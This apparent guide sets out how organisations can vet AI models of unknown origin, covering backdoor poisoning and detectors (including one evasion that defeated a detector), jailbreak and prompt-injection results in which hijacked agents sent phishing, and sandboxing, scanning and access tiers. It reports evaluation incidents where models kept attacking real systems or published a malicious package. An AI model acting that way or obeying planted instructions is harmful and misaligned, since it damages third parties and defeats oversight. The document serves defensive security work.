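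The results have limits. The backdoor produced gibberish, which does no lasting damage and is easy to measure, and a subtler one might need more examples. The largest model was also far smaller than today's leading ones. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. Even so, a buyer should not be reassured by a vendor's statement that only a tiny share of its data came from unchecked sources. An honest vendor with good records could also miss 250 bad pages among millions, so the same tests are worth running on a model whose origin is known.

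### How well detectors work

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched the TrojAI programme in 2019 to develop backdoor detectors, and NIST helped to test them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it worked best on small models and when the testers had similar models for comparison. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input that causes suspicious behaviour. It takes far more computing, but was arguably the more successful in the programme's competitions.

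One inversion tool, PICCOLO, scored around 0.9 in its developers' test on 3,839 text models, about half of them backdoored. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reese and colleagues are much less hopeful about today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and the trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

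Researchers have found that clean models develop accidental weaknesses that resemble backdoors. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. Detectors can mistake such shortcuts for deliberate triggers. The shortcuts may be worth fixing anyway, since an attacker could exploit them.

Several newer detectors are designed for language models:

- Microsoft's scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then looks for fragments that affect the model as a trigger would.
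- Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a fine-tuned model with the model it started from, and looks for a token to which the fine-tuning made the weights unusually sensitive. The suspect model never has to run.
- Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts. They then look for prompts on which the two still differ.
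- *EntropyScan* (2026) examines how models that accept both images and text distribute their attention over a picture.
- *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) needs no weights. It repeatedly feeds the model's answers back to it and watches for the hidden behaviour.

Microsoft's announcement gives no detection rates, so the figures below for its scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which summarises the research.

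| Detector | What the tester needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The weights | 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful response | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar | The weights, the original base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it | Part of the trigger in 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models, or 2 of 6 without a correction for different training settings |
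| Haselhorst and colleagues | The weights, a clean reference model and varied prompts | Prompts related to the trigger ranked well above chance in eight backdoored models | No rate, because the method only ranks prompts |
| *EntropyScan* | The model's internal attention values | About 97% of 96 models | 0 of 96 clean models |
| *Output-to-Input Loops* | Only the ability to send prompts | A trigger in 2.16% of attempts | 0.17% of attempts on clean models |

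These results overstate how reliable the scanner is. Microsoft's scanner passed all 13 clean models, but by the earlier arithmetic, so few tests mean the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner also missed about one backdoor in eight, and it did worse when the hidden behaviour varied, as when a model writes insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1 405B has almost 30 times as many. Microsoft advises customers to use the scanner alongside other defences.

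Different detectors can also fail on different backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the method behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor they had trained, and found only weak signs of the memorised examples that the method depends on.

Most of these tests used backdoors that researchers had planted without trying to evade the detector. But Khilar, an independent researcher, tested his method against an attacker who trained the model specifically to hide the trigger from it. The method failed every time, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Haselhorst and colleagues report a better result, since the evasion they tried could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. However, they tried only one natural approach, and a determined attacker could look for others.

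Missing provenance also makes detection harder. Khilar's method needs a trusted copy of the base model, so an insurer can't use it without knowing which model the broker's supplier started from. Haselhorst and colleagues' method can use a clean model from another family, which suits this case better. If the model is hosted, the insurer can use only methods that work by sending prompts. On one model, Llama 3.2, the loop method found one trigger in 190 attempts and raised two false alarms in 193 attempts on the clean version.

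Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 88% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 88 backdoored ones and 999 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. A public hub could not delete models on that basis. The insurer can be stricter, because it loses little by rejecting a harmless model if it has others to choose from.

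An organization should usually reject a flagged model rather than try to repair it. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of the weakness an unsolved problem, because some of it may remain after treatment. In one of Khilar's tests, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after he restored all the weights his method had examined to their original values.

### What tests reveal about DeepSeek

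Tests are much better at finding weaknesses that nobody has hidden than ones that someone has. At the end of September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

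The security results are the most relevant to access. BABL AI's summary, *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*, reports that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they worked with. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing messages and ran malware. CAISI also tested *jailbreaking*, which means wording a forbidden request so that the model complies. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of such requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

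An insurer could act on these results without knowing anything about DeepSeek's training data. A model this easily hijacked should not read letters from strangers while it has access to the claims database. The percentages are more useful than the ratio of 12, because a buyer cannot tell from the ratio how often an agent would be hijacked.

The main reason for caution is political. The White House had ordered such evaluations in its plan for American leadership in AI, and South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) notes that the report called Chinese models "adversary AI". In NIST's press release, the Commerce Secretary declared that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". An agency with this message to deliver might choose tests or competitors that support it. The measurements could still be correct, and because DeepSeek publishes its weights, buyers can repeat the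 tests that matter to them.

NIST reports that CAISI, in its later evaluation of DeepSeek V4, ran the model on rented processors with the developer's recommended settings. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test to make sure that a faulty set-up wasn't holding the model back. A buyer can repeat this check cheaply. If the buyer can't reproduce the published score, the settings may be wrong or the files may belong to another model. The identity tests for hosted services also try to establish whether a model is the one claimed.

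The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, shows how much the choice of inputs matters. NIST reports that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Testing only in English would have revealed only part of this pattern. CAISI had also expanded its questions since the first DeepSeek report, and warns against comparing the two reports' scores directly.

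### Insecure code after sensitive words

The security company CrowdStrike found a weakness in DeepSeek-R1 that looks more like a backdoor. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (20 November 2025) reports that the model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws if the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, even though those subjects had nothing to do with the programming task. The increase is relative, so a rate of 20% would become 30%. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* adds that the model refused to write any code for about half of the politically sensitive prompts.

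Uren (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that CrowdStrike first gave DeepSeek and other leading models prompts without sensitive words to establish a baseline. Every model writes some insecure code, so CrowdStrike needed this baseline to separate the effect of the sensitive words from the model's ordinary mistakes.

The finding does not show sabotage. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*. As a possible explanation, CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to respect the party's values may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike sells security products, so independent replication would strengthen the finding. The flaws are equally dangerous to a customer who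 runs the code, whatever their cause.

CrowdStrike found the pattern because it knew where DeepSeek came from and which subjects its developer might have trained it to avoid. A tester with an anonymous copy of the same weights would have had less reason to mention those subjects in a request for code. Provenance can therefore make testing more effective by suggesting inputs that a random sample of ordinary work would miss.

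### When the developer is known

A buyer who knows exactly who made a model still has to test what it does. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that three of the company's own models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic began its investigation after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in.

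In the tests, the models had to find a piece of secret text on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise and mostly used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

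The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems but continued the attack and gained access to several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned that it was not and published a malicious Python package, which ran on 15 systems. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

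Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure in running the tests than to a failure of the models' values, though it admitted that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of what it wanted. It found no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and says the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the behaviour. This is the company's own assessment, published while it was still arranging an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two companies' disclosures within nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry, though they show that the risk is real.

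Anthropic found the incidents in only six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If every run had carried the same risk, a batch of 3,000 runs would have had a 12% chance of including at least one incident. A signature or build record would not have helped either, since Anthropic knew which models it was running and had trained them itself. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, and neither it nor Irregular knew that this was false.

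## How is an unverifiable model confined to lower-trust paths?

An organisation that cannot establish who made a model, or how, can still use it if it puts the model on a *lower-trust path*, where the model has no sensitive data or passwords and cannot change anything important until someone has checked its answers. This reduces the harm from an ordinary mistake, or from a backdoor that no test found, but does not make the model itself any safer.

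A lower-trust path needs both a loading boundary, which limits what the model's files can do to the machine that opens them, and an output boundary, which limits what the model's answers can cause. A model on a sealed machine can still write a false summary that a clerk copies into a claim, and reviewing every summary does not stop malicious code from running when the model loads. With a hosted model, the customer controls only what it sends and what it does with the answers.

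### Least privilege and Biba's rule

The principle of least privilege comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. They held that every program and every user should work with only the permissions the job requires. A model that sorts incoming letters by subject has to read them, but it doesn't have to delete them or log in as an administrator.

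Least privilege says little about what happens to a model's answers once they leave it. Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation addressed that problem in a 1977 report for the US Air Force, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*. In his strictest scheme, every program and every piece of data has an integrity level, and two rules apply:

- A program must not write to data at a higher level than its own. An unverified model could not change the claims database.
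- A program must not read data at a lower level than its own. The payment system could not act on the unverified model's notes.

The reading rule is easier to forget, but bad data does the same harm if a trusted program fetches it. Military secrecy rules work in the opposite direction, stopping secrets from reaching people without clearance. An insurer needs both kinds of rule to keep medical reports away from the unverified model and the model's answers out of the claims database.

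Applied literally, Biba's rules would make the model useless to a claims department, because nothing it wrote could affect a claim. In practice, an organisation allows an exception in which a person or a simple trusted program checks the model's answer and, if it passes, enters it under their own authority. This protects claims only to the extent that the check catches bad answers.

### Quarantine and scanning

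NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to keep external data on dedicated, isolated systems, test it automatically, and move it to internal systems only after it passes a basic check. This advice is for datasets, but the same steps suit model files. The insurer would download one fixed version of the model to a dedicated machine, record the hash of every file, and scan the files before any program loads them.

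Scanners can flag harmless models or miss malicious ones, and reducing one error often increases the other. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested its own scanner and three existing ones on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models stored in the unsafe Pickle format.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Malicious files missed, among those scanned | Harmless files wrongly flagged, among those scanned |
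|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

The miss rates understate the scanners' failures because they exclude files the scanners could not examine. ModelScan missed seven malicious files and, by the paper's figures, failed to scan another nine, so it caught 76 of the 92, or 83%. None of the three existing scanners could examine seven samples that earlier researchers had packaged to avoid inspection. The malicious models that ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face had evaded detection in much the same way. An intake process should therefore reject any file that a scanner cannot finish reading.

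False alarms also matter, because they can lead people to ignore warnings. Hugging Face had marked 21 of the recent files in the study as unsafe. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that made legitimate use of a Python function that an attacker could also use. Hugging Face also labeled about a third of the files it had scanned "caution".

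DITTO does better by tracing what each suspicious function is used for and asking a language model whether that use makes sense. However, its developers also built the set of test files, and the result depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, and most of those it missed were harmless demonstrations of an attack. An attacker might also hide text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted the one such attempt its developers describe, but they do not claim it would resist a sophisticated one.

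A scanner's record on known attacks is a poor guide to whether it will catch files made to defeat it. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that one class of purpose-built malicious files evaded detection 63% of the time across the ten scanners tested. A clean scan justifies continuing the intake, but not opening the file on an ordinary office computer.

### Conversion to a safer format

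A file format that cannot hold code removes most of this problem. The best known is safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022. A safetensors file contains only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent auditors have examined the format and that security specialists consider it secure.

Pickle remains common. Kellas and colleagues looked at 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. About 44.9% contained Pickle files, and 21% offered no other format. Qin and colleagues found Pickle in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, but they counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The difference suggests that new models use Pickle less, while people keep downloading the old ones. Well-known publishers, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and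 IBM, still release new Pickle files.

If the publisher already offers a safetensors version, the insurer should download that and leave the Pickle file behind. Otherwise it can convert the model itself:

1. On the quarantined machine, open the Pickle file with PyTorch's restricted loader, which allows only a short list of functions. PyTorch has used this loader by default since version 2.6, but some libraries turn it off.
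2. Copy the weights into a new safetensors file.
3. Load the new file separately and check that every number matches the original.
4. Record the new file's hash and sign it for internal use.
5. Remove the Pickle file from anywhere a program might load it.

Kellas and colleagues found that publishers often keep the old Pickle file beside the converted one. The old file remains a danger to anyone whose software loads it instead.

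Conversion covers only the weights, so the insurer should check the other files separately and refuse any custom loading code. Conversion also leaves the values of the weights unchanged, so it doesn't remove a backdoor or any malware hidden in them for another program to extract. NCSC New Zealand suggests that compressing, pruning or fine-tuning a model can disrupt the hidden malware, though this often reduces the model's performance.

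### The isolated machine

Some malicious files will get past all of this, so the machine that runs the model should contain nothing worth stealing and have no way to send anything out. Unit 42's experiment with abandoned account names showed how much the environment matters. For the insurer, a suitable one would have:

- no connection to the internet or to internal systems, apart from one narrow channel through which requests arrive and answers leave
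- no passwords, keys or cloud permissions, including any that the cloud company attaches automatically
- read-only copies of the approved files, and no shared drives
- limits on memory and running time
- logs on a different machine, where the model's software cannot alter them

Cutting off the internet also reveals whether the model's software was quietly downloading something at start-up, because the model will then fail to load.

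The Coalition for Secure AI also suggests that the operator record which functions the model's software normally calls and monitor for departures from that pattern. If software that has only done arithmetic tries to open a network connection, the operator should stop it and investigate. This method depends on a clean baseline, which the insurer would have to create during testing because a broker with an anonymous model has none to provide.

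### What the answers may do

A model on a sealed machine can still cause harm through its answers. Five restrictions limit what those answers can reveal or trigger.

The model receives only public or redacted data, so it cannot leak a medical report that it was never given. The insurer has to redact the data first, using a program or another model that it trusts.

Any tools the model can use are read-only. Web searches can leak information, so the insurer might give the model a stored copy of the policy documents to search instead.

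The model answers in a fixed format. If it has to choose one of five categories, its answer carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information, while a 300-word summary can carry thousands. An ordinary program can reject any other answer. The model can still choose the wrong category, so no category should trigger a payment by itself.

On a lower-trust path, no software automatically runs the model's output. The receiving program treats any command, database query or web link the model writes as plain text. This restriction would have blocked part of the attack through the GGUF chat templates.

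A person reviews the model's answer before it reaches a sensitive system. The reviewer also needs the original documents, to see what the model left out.

### NIST's controls and the agentic AI guidance

The central principle of NIST's SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), is that a request should not be trusted just because it comes from inside an organisation's network. A *policy decision point* decides whether to allow each request, and a *policy enforcement point* between the requester and the resource applies the decision. NIST had mainly people, devices and ordinary programs in mind, but the design also suits models well. A model's request for a document goes to a gateway, which checks whether that model may have that document for that task, so the model never holds the credentials for the document store.

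SP 800-53 contains several controls that an organisation can apply to the lower-trust path.

| Restriction | Control in SP 800-53 |
|---|---|
| Open new files in a temporary, isolated environment | SC-44, detonation chambers |
| Run the approved model on an isolated machine | CM-7(6) and CM-7(7), confined environments |
| Block connections to other networks | SC-7, boundary protection |
| Send only permitted data | AC-4, information flow enforcement |
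| Give the model few tools, all read-only | AC-6, least privilege |
| Reject answers in the wrong format | SI-10, input validation |
| Never run the output automatically | SC-18(4), mobile code |
| Have someone else approve the result | AC-5, separation of duties |

The closest match is an enhancement of the control *CM-7 Least Functionality*. It allows executable code that comes with little or no warranty, or without source code, to run only in a confined environment and with explicit approval from people the organisation has named. Most free models on public hubs come without a warranty. The rule clearly applies to a Pickle file or a loading script, which can execute code, but a safetensors file is arguably just data. An organisation that wants the rule to cover weights should say so in its own policy.

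The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-44* explains that detonation chambers are for quickly finding out whether a file is malicious, not for running it long term. The insurer could use one during intake but would need a separate machine for daily work. The controls on *SC-18 Mobile Code* prevent automatic execution of code from elsewhere and can restrict permitted code to confined virtual machines. It is reasonable to extend them to code written by a model, although the text doesn't mention this use.

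These matches are informal. NIST is planning control overlays for AI and asked for comments by 13 February 2026 on an outline for predictive AI, ahead of a first public draft.

The security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents on 30 April 2026 (NSA, 2026). An agent here is a model that plans and takes actions with tools. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The Australian Signals Directorate repeated the advice for individuals on 11 August.

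The five countries' advice applies to any model that acts as an agent, wherever it came from, so a signed model from a famous developer would still have to stay with low-risk work. An unverified model should get even less access, perhaps no tools at all. The insurer has more freedom with a model that only summarises text for a person to read, because that model is not an agent in this sense.

Many of the agencies' recommendations match the restrictions above. They recommend running agents on isolated systems, limiting tools to an approved list of regularly checked versions, and requiring human approval for actions that could have serious consequences or be hard to reverse. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

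They also recommend checking permissions at every request, as NIST's architecture does. In one of their scenarios, a customer-support agent receives broad access at startup and keeps using those permissions. After an attacker compromises a scheduling tool connected to the agent, the agent can still call account functions that should have required a fresh check. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

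### Dividing a request

Suppose the insurer has two models. Fernhill has supplied good evidence for its claims model, which runs on the insurer's own machines. The broker's anonymous model is much better at explaining policy wording in plain language. A claims handler asks whether a customer's policy covers physiotherapy after a collision, and wants a letter explaining the answer. The customer's file contains her name, address and medical report.

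| Step | Who does it | Sees personal records? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fill in a form with the policy type, treatment, number of sessions and cause | Fernhill's model | Yes |
| 2. Check that each field holds a permitted value, then add the published policy wording | An ordinary program | Only the form |
| 3. Return "covered", "not covered" or "unclear", a clause number, and a draft letter with a blank for the name | The broker's model | Only the form |
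| 4. Check that the clause exists, remove any links, and reject other formats | An ordinary program | Only the form |
| 5. Compare the draft with the clause and the file, then decide | The claims handler | Yes |
| 6. Add the name and address and send the letter | An ordinary program | Yes |

Letting Fernhill's model check the draft would break Biba's reading rule, even though the model already has the file. The draft might contain a hidden instruction, such as to add details from the medical report to the letter, and the model might follow it. An ordinary program that only fills in blanks can't carry out such an instruction.

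The form limits the information the broker's model receives about the customer, but it doesn't make her fully anonymous. An unusual treatment might identify someone in a small town. On an isolated machine, the model can pass that information on only through its answer. If the model were hosted, the form would leave the insurer's control, so the insurer should include less in it or not send it at all.

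Some requests, such as disputes that depend on a doctor's exact words, won't fit the form and should stay with Fernhill's model or go to a person. That choice should follow a fixed rule, because a model that decides when it needs more data could request everything. The insurer should also test whether the broker's model writes noticeably better letters than Fernhill's. If it doesn't, the division isn't worth the trouble.

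### Where confinement leaks

Output from an unverified model can end up in trusted systems even if every technical barrier works, most obviously as generated code. A developer might ask the model for a script, find that it works on an isolated machine, and merge it into the claims software. The script then runs with that software's permissions, and nobody remembers where it came from. CrowdStrike's findings about DeepSeek suggest that such code can be less secure in circumstances a tester wouldn't think to try. The insurer should label the code's origin, scan it, check any new library it adds, and have someone other than the person who asked for it approve the merge.

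Many AI systems save notes for later conversations, so a bad answer can affect later decisions. The agencies also warn that material from memory can carry hidden instructions into an agent's input. If the broker's model saves a note that one garage's invoices need no checking, and Fernhill's model later reads it, a low-trust answer becomes part of a high-trust decision. To prevent this, each trust level needs its own memory. Every note should record which model wrote it and expire after a set time. If the insurer stops trusting a model, it should also delete that model's notes.

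Shared credentials defeat the separation more directly. An engineer might save time by giving both models the same key to the document store. The broker's model could then open whatever Fernhill's can, and the logs would not show which model opened a file. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case in which an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's wide permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because the actions are logged under a trusted identity. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when the job is done. The broker's model should have no key, because the gateway can fetch what the model needs.

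Human review can become a formality. If one draft in 1,000 contains a serious error and a handler reads 50 a day, she will see one about every 20 working days. After weeks of correct drafts, she may well stop reading closely. The agencies propose ranking actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which would let the insurer save human attention for the decisions that need it. The insurer can also ask handlers to record their own judgement before they see the model's draft, and plant drafts with known errors to measure how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures. If handlers catch only half of the planted errors, the insurer should not count their approval as a strong safeguard.

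### What the restrictions cost

Even a well-designed restriction on loading models can block harmless ones. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only Pickle files and found that 15.4% contained at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loader would refuse. Users downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in one month. Their tool, PickleBall, creates a separate list of permitted functions for each software library. In tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of the harmless ones.

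A false alarm can also take an expert hours to resolve, because they have to read the file's instructions and compare them with the library's code. By contrast, NCSC New Zealand says safer formats rarely have significant downsides. That is probably true when the publisher already provides the model in one, and most of the difficulty is with older or unusual models.

The drawbacks of restricting a model's answers are harder to quantify, and the agencies give no figures for their own recommendations. Redaction removes information that some tasks need. For example, a model can't determine whether a policy was in force if the accident date is redacted. Review also takes staff time. If the insurer handles 200,000 claims a year and each review takes two minutes, it needs almost 6,700 hours of review a year, or the working time of about four people.

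The insurer can measure how redaction affects quality before it commits. In a test environment, it could run Fernhill's model twice on 300 closed claims, once with the complete files and once with only the redacted forms, and compare both sets of answers with the handlers' decisions. Using Fernhill's model for both runs keeps the full files away from the broker's model. If Fernhill's model does much worse with the redacted forms, the broker's model would probably do poorly with them too.

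The agencies tell organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards for agents mature. They also suggest considering other ways to handle a repetitive task, including dropping it. The insurer might get most of what it wanted from the broker's model by using well-written letter templates, which would not need to be quarantined.

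## How does an organisation turn the evidence into an access decision?

The simplest way is to start with what the organisation wants the model to do and the access this needs. The organisation lists the evidence required for that access and checks each item. It then grants the highest level of access for which it has all the required evidence. If the evidence doesn't support the intended access, the organisation uses a lower-trust path or denies access.

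Organisations often score suppliers by adding up points, which suits matters such as price and support, where a strength can make up for a weakness. Adding points works badly for a model's integrity, because most evidence is useless if the customer cannot tell which files it describes.

### The decision procedure

1. Write down the task, the data the model will read, the tools it will use and anything it may change.
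2. Look up the evidence required for the riskiest item on that list.
3. Verify each piece of evidence, and record who checked it, how and when.
4. Grant the highest level of access whose requirements the model meets in full.
5. If the model doesn't meet the requirements for the lowest level, refuse it.

The first step in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), written for American healthcare organisations, is a form that an organisation completes before it signs a contract, starts a pilot or switches on an AI feature in software it already owns. The form covers prohibited as well as intended uses. Under the guide, organisations should also ask at the outset whether the job needs AI at all.

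In the third step, missing evidence and failed evidence call for different responses. A model with no signature may be good, so the organisation can confine it. If the signature is invalid or comes from the wrong account, somebody may have tampered with the files. The cause may also be harmless, such as an interrupted download, but nobody should load the files until the organisation has found it.

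The organisation should also set its pass marks before it sees any results, because a team that already likes a model can usually find a reason to lower them.

### Matching evidence to access

The table below shows which evidence is needed for each level of access to a sensitive system. No authority publishes such a table, so this one combines the kinds of evidence described so far, and an organisation should adapt it to its own risks. The columns are the five steps of access from the insurer's claims department. The first column is also the lower-trust path, where a person reviews the answers.

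| Evidence | Ordinary data | Sensitive data | Call tools | Write to systems | Hold credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed version: a recorded hash of every file, or a pinned version of a hosted model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| For downloaded files, a completed scan and a format that cannot carry code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The customer's own tests on the task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
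| Confirmed origin: a signature from the expected publisher, or a contract with the company that runs the model | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model card and bill of materials for that version | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An independent report on the security of the machines that run it, or the customer's own review if it runs the model | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests with hidden instructions in the input | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
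| A signed record of the training or last fine-tuning and, for a hosted model, remote attestation | | | | Yes | Yes |
| An outside evaluation of that version with the tools it will use | | | | | Yes |

Few vendors can supply the last two items today, so under this table hardly any model may write to a sensitive system by itself. A person or a simple checking program has to make the change. That may be too strict for minor changes that are easy to undo, such as a subject label on an incoming letter, and an organisation could reasonably not require the training record for those.

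The table's requirements are less strict for hosted models. A customer must check a signature on a downloaded model before the model reads sensitive data, but with a hosted model the customer has to rely on the vendor's assurance that a pinned version stays the same. The requirements differ because the vendor's model files never run on the customer's machines, an outside auditor has examined the vendor's controls, and the customer can sue the vendor. None of these proves which model is answering, so the table requires remote attestation before a hosted model may change anything.

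### Why a good score cannot replace integrity

Suppose a buyer awards up to 25 points each for integrity, documentation, test results and reputation, and approves any model that scores at least 70. A model with no integrity evidence can score 75 and pass. The fake Privacy Filter would have scored well on documentation and reputation.

The points for documentation and published tests apply to a particular set of files. If the buyer cannot show that it has those files, even an excellent safety evaluation may be of a different model.

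If the buyer records the hash of the model files it tests, it can later show that it is running the same files. Even for an unsigned model, it can then show that the files have not changed since they arrived. This is enough for work with ordinary data, but it does not show what happened to the files before then.

Other kinds of evidence can make up for gaps in one another. If a model card contains little about known failures, the buyer can run more tests of its own, because model cards and tests both help predict how the model will behave.

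The health-sector guide also has a points system for rating the risk of a tool's use. A hospital gives the tool 0 to 3 points each for patient safety, influence on clinical decisions, autonomy, sensitivity of data, and bias. A total of up to 4 is low risk, 5 to 8 medium, 9 to 12 high and 13 to 15 critical. A tool that scores 3 for both patient safety and data sensitivity, and 0 for the rest, would total 6 and count as medium. To guard against this, the Health Sector Coordinating Council tells hospitals to use the higher tier if the score conflicts with its written definitions. Certain features, such as clinical actions without human approval, make a tool critical whatever its total.

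### How published schemes compare

The health-sector guide comes closest to the table above, but its four tiers are based on how much harm a tool could do, and higher tiers require more controls. Every tool needs a security review and a plan for human oversight. Medium-risk tools also need a validation plan and contract terms on updates. High-risk tools need formal test results, a bias assessment and a tested fallback. For critical tools, the hospital should also consider independent validation. A hospital needs both the guide and the table, because the guide covers fairness and clinical safety, which the table leaves out.

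The Coalition for Secure AI's *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains* describes three levels of maturity in model signing. The first uses a signature to protect the finished model. The second adds linked signatures that trace the model back to its dependencies. The third adds signed statements in a standard form, so that software can apply the organisation's policy automatically. These levels describe how well an organisation signs and tracks models, but they don't specify how much access to allow at each level. The first level would meet the table's requirement for confirmed origin, and the third could supply the signed training record.

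The UK government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice is a voluntary baseline with 13 principles and does not define tiers of access. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* explains how to apply it in different situations, including a hospital whose chatbot, built on an outside company's model, gives general health advice and books appointments. Risk determines how often an organisation repeats its checks, from continuously or daily in high-risk cases to quarterly or yearly in low-risk ones. The guide does not cover how to verify that an organisation has complied.

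### A hospital with three candidates

Suppose an American hospital wants a model to summarise patients' records before appointments. The model would also search the hospital's drug guide and file each summary in the patient's record. The hospital is considering three models:

- a hosted model from a large vendor
- an open-weight model that its developer has signed
- a fine-tuned version of that open-weight model, which an unknown person has published on a public hub without a signature

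The hospital first classifies the use. Under the health-sector guide's definitions, it is medium risk if a clinician reviews every summary. The hospital scores it 2 for patient safety, 2 for influence on decisions, 1 for autonomy, 3 for data and 1 for bias. But the total of 9 means high risk, so the hospital follows the rules for the high tier.

It then tests each model on 300 invented patient records and on 300 letters with hidden instructions. It has already decided to accept at most 10 serious errors, and to give a model tools only if it follows none of the hidden instructions.

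| Evidence | Hosted model | Signed open-weight model | Community fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Pinned, on the vendor's word | Hash of every file | Hash of every file, from the day of download |
| Safe loading | No files to load | Safetensors, clean scan | Pickle, which the hospital scans and converts |
| Serious errors in 300 summaries | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Confirmed origin | Contract with the vendor | Valid signature from the developer | None |
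| Model card and bill of materials | Both, without details of the training data | Both, without details of the training data | A short card that names the base model |
| Security of the machines | SOC 2 Type 2 report | The hospital's own review | The hospital's own review |
| Hidden instructions obeyed, out of 300 | 0 | 11 | 14 |
| Training record or remote attestation | None | None | None |
| Highest access | Patient records and read-only tools | Patient records | Ordinary data |

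The hosted model is allowed to read records and search the drug guide. By the earlier calculation for clean test runs, it could still obey up to about 1% of hidden instructions like those in the test, so the hospital gives it no web search. The hospital also needs a *business associate agreement*, the contract that US health-privacy law requires when an outside company handles patients' records on a hospital's behalf. If the vendor refuses to sign one, the hosted model gets no patient records, however good its other evidence is.

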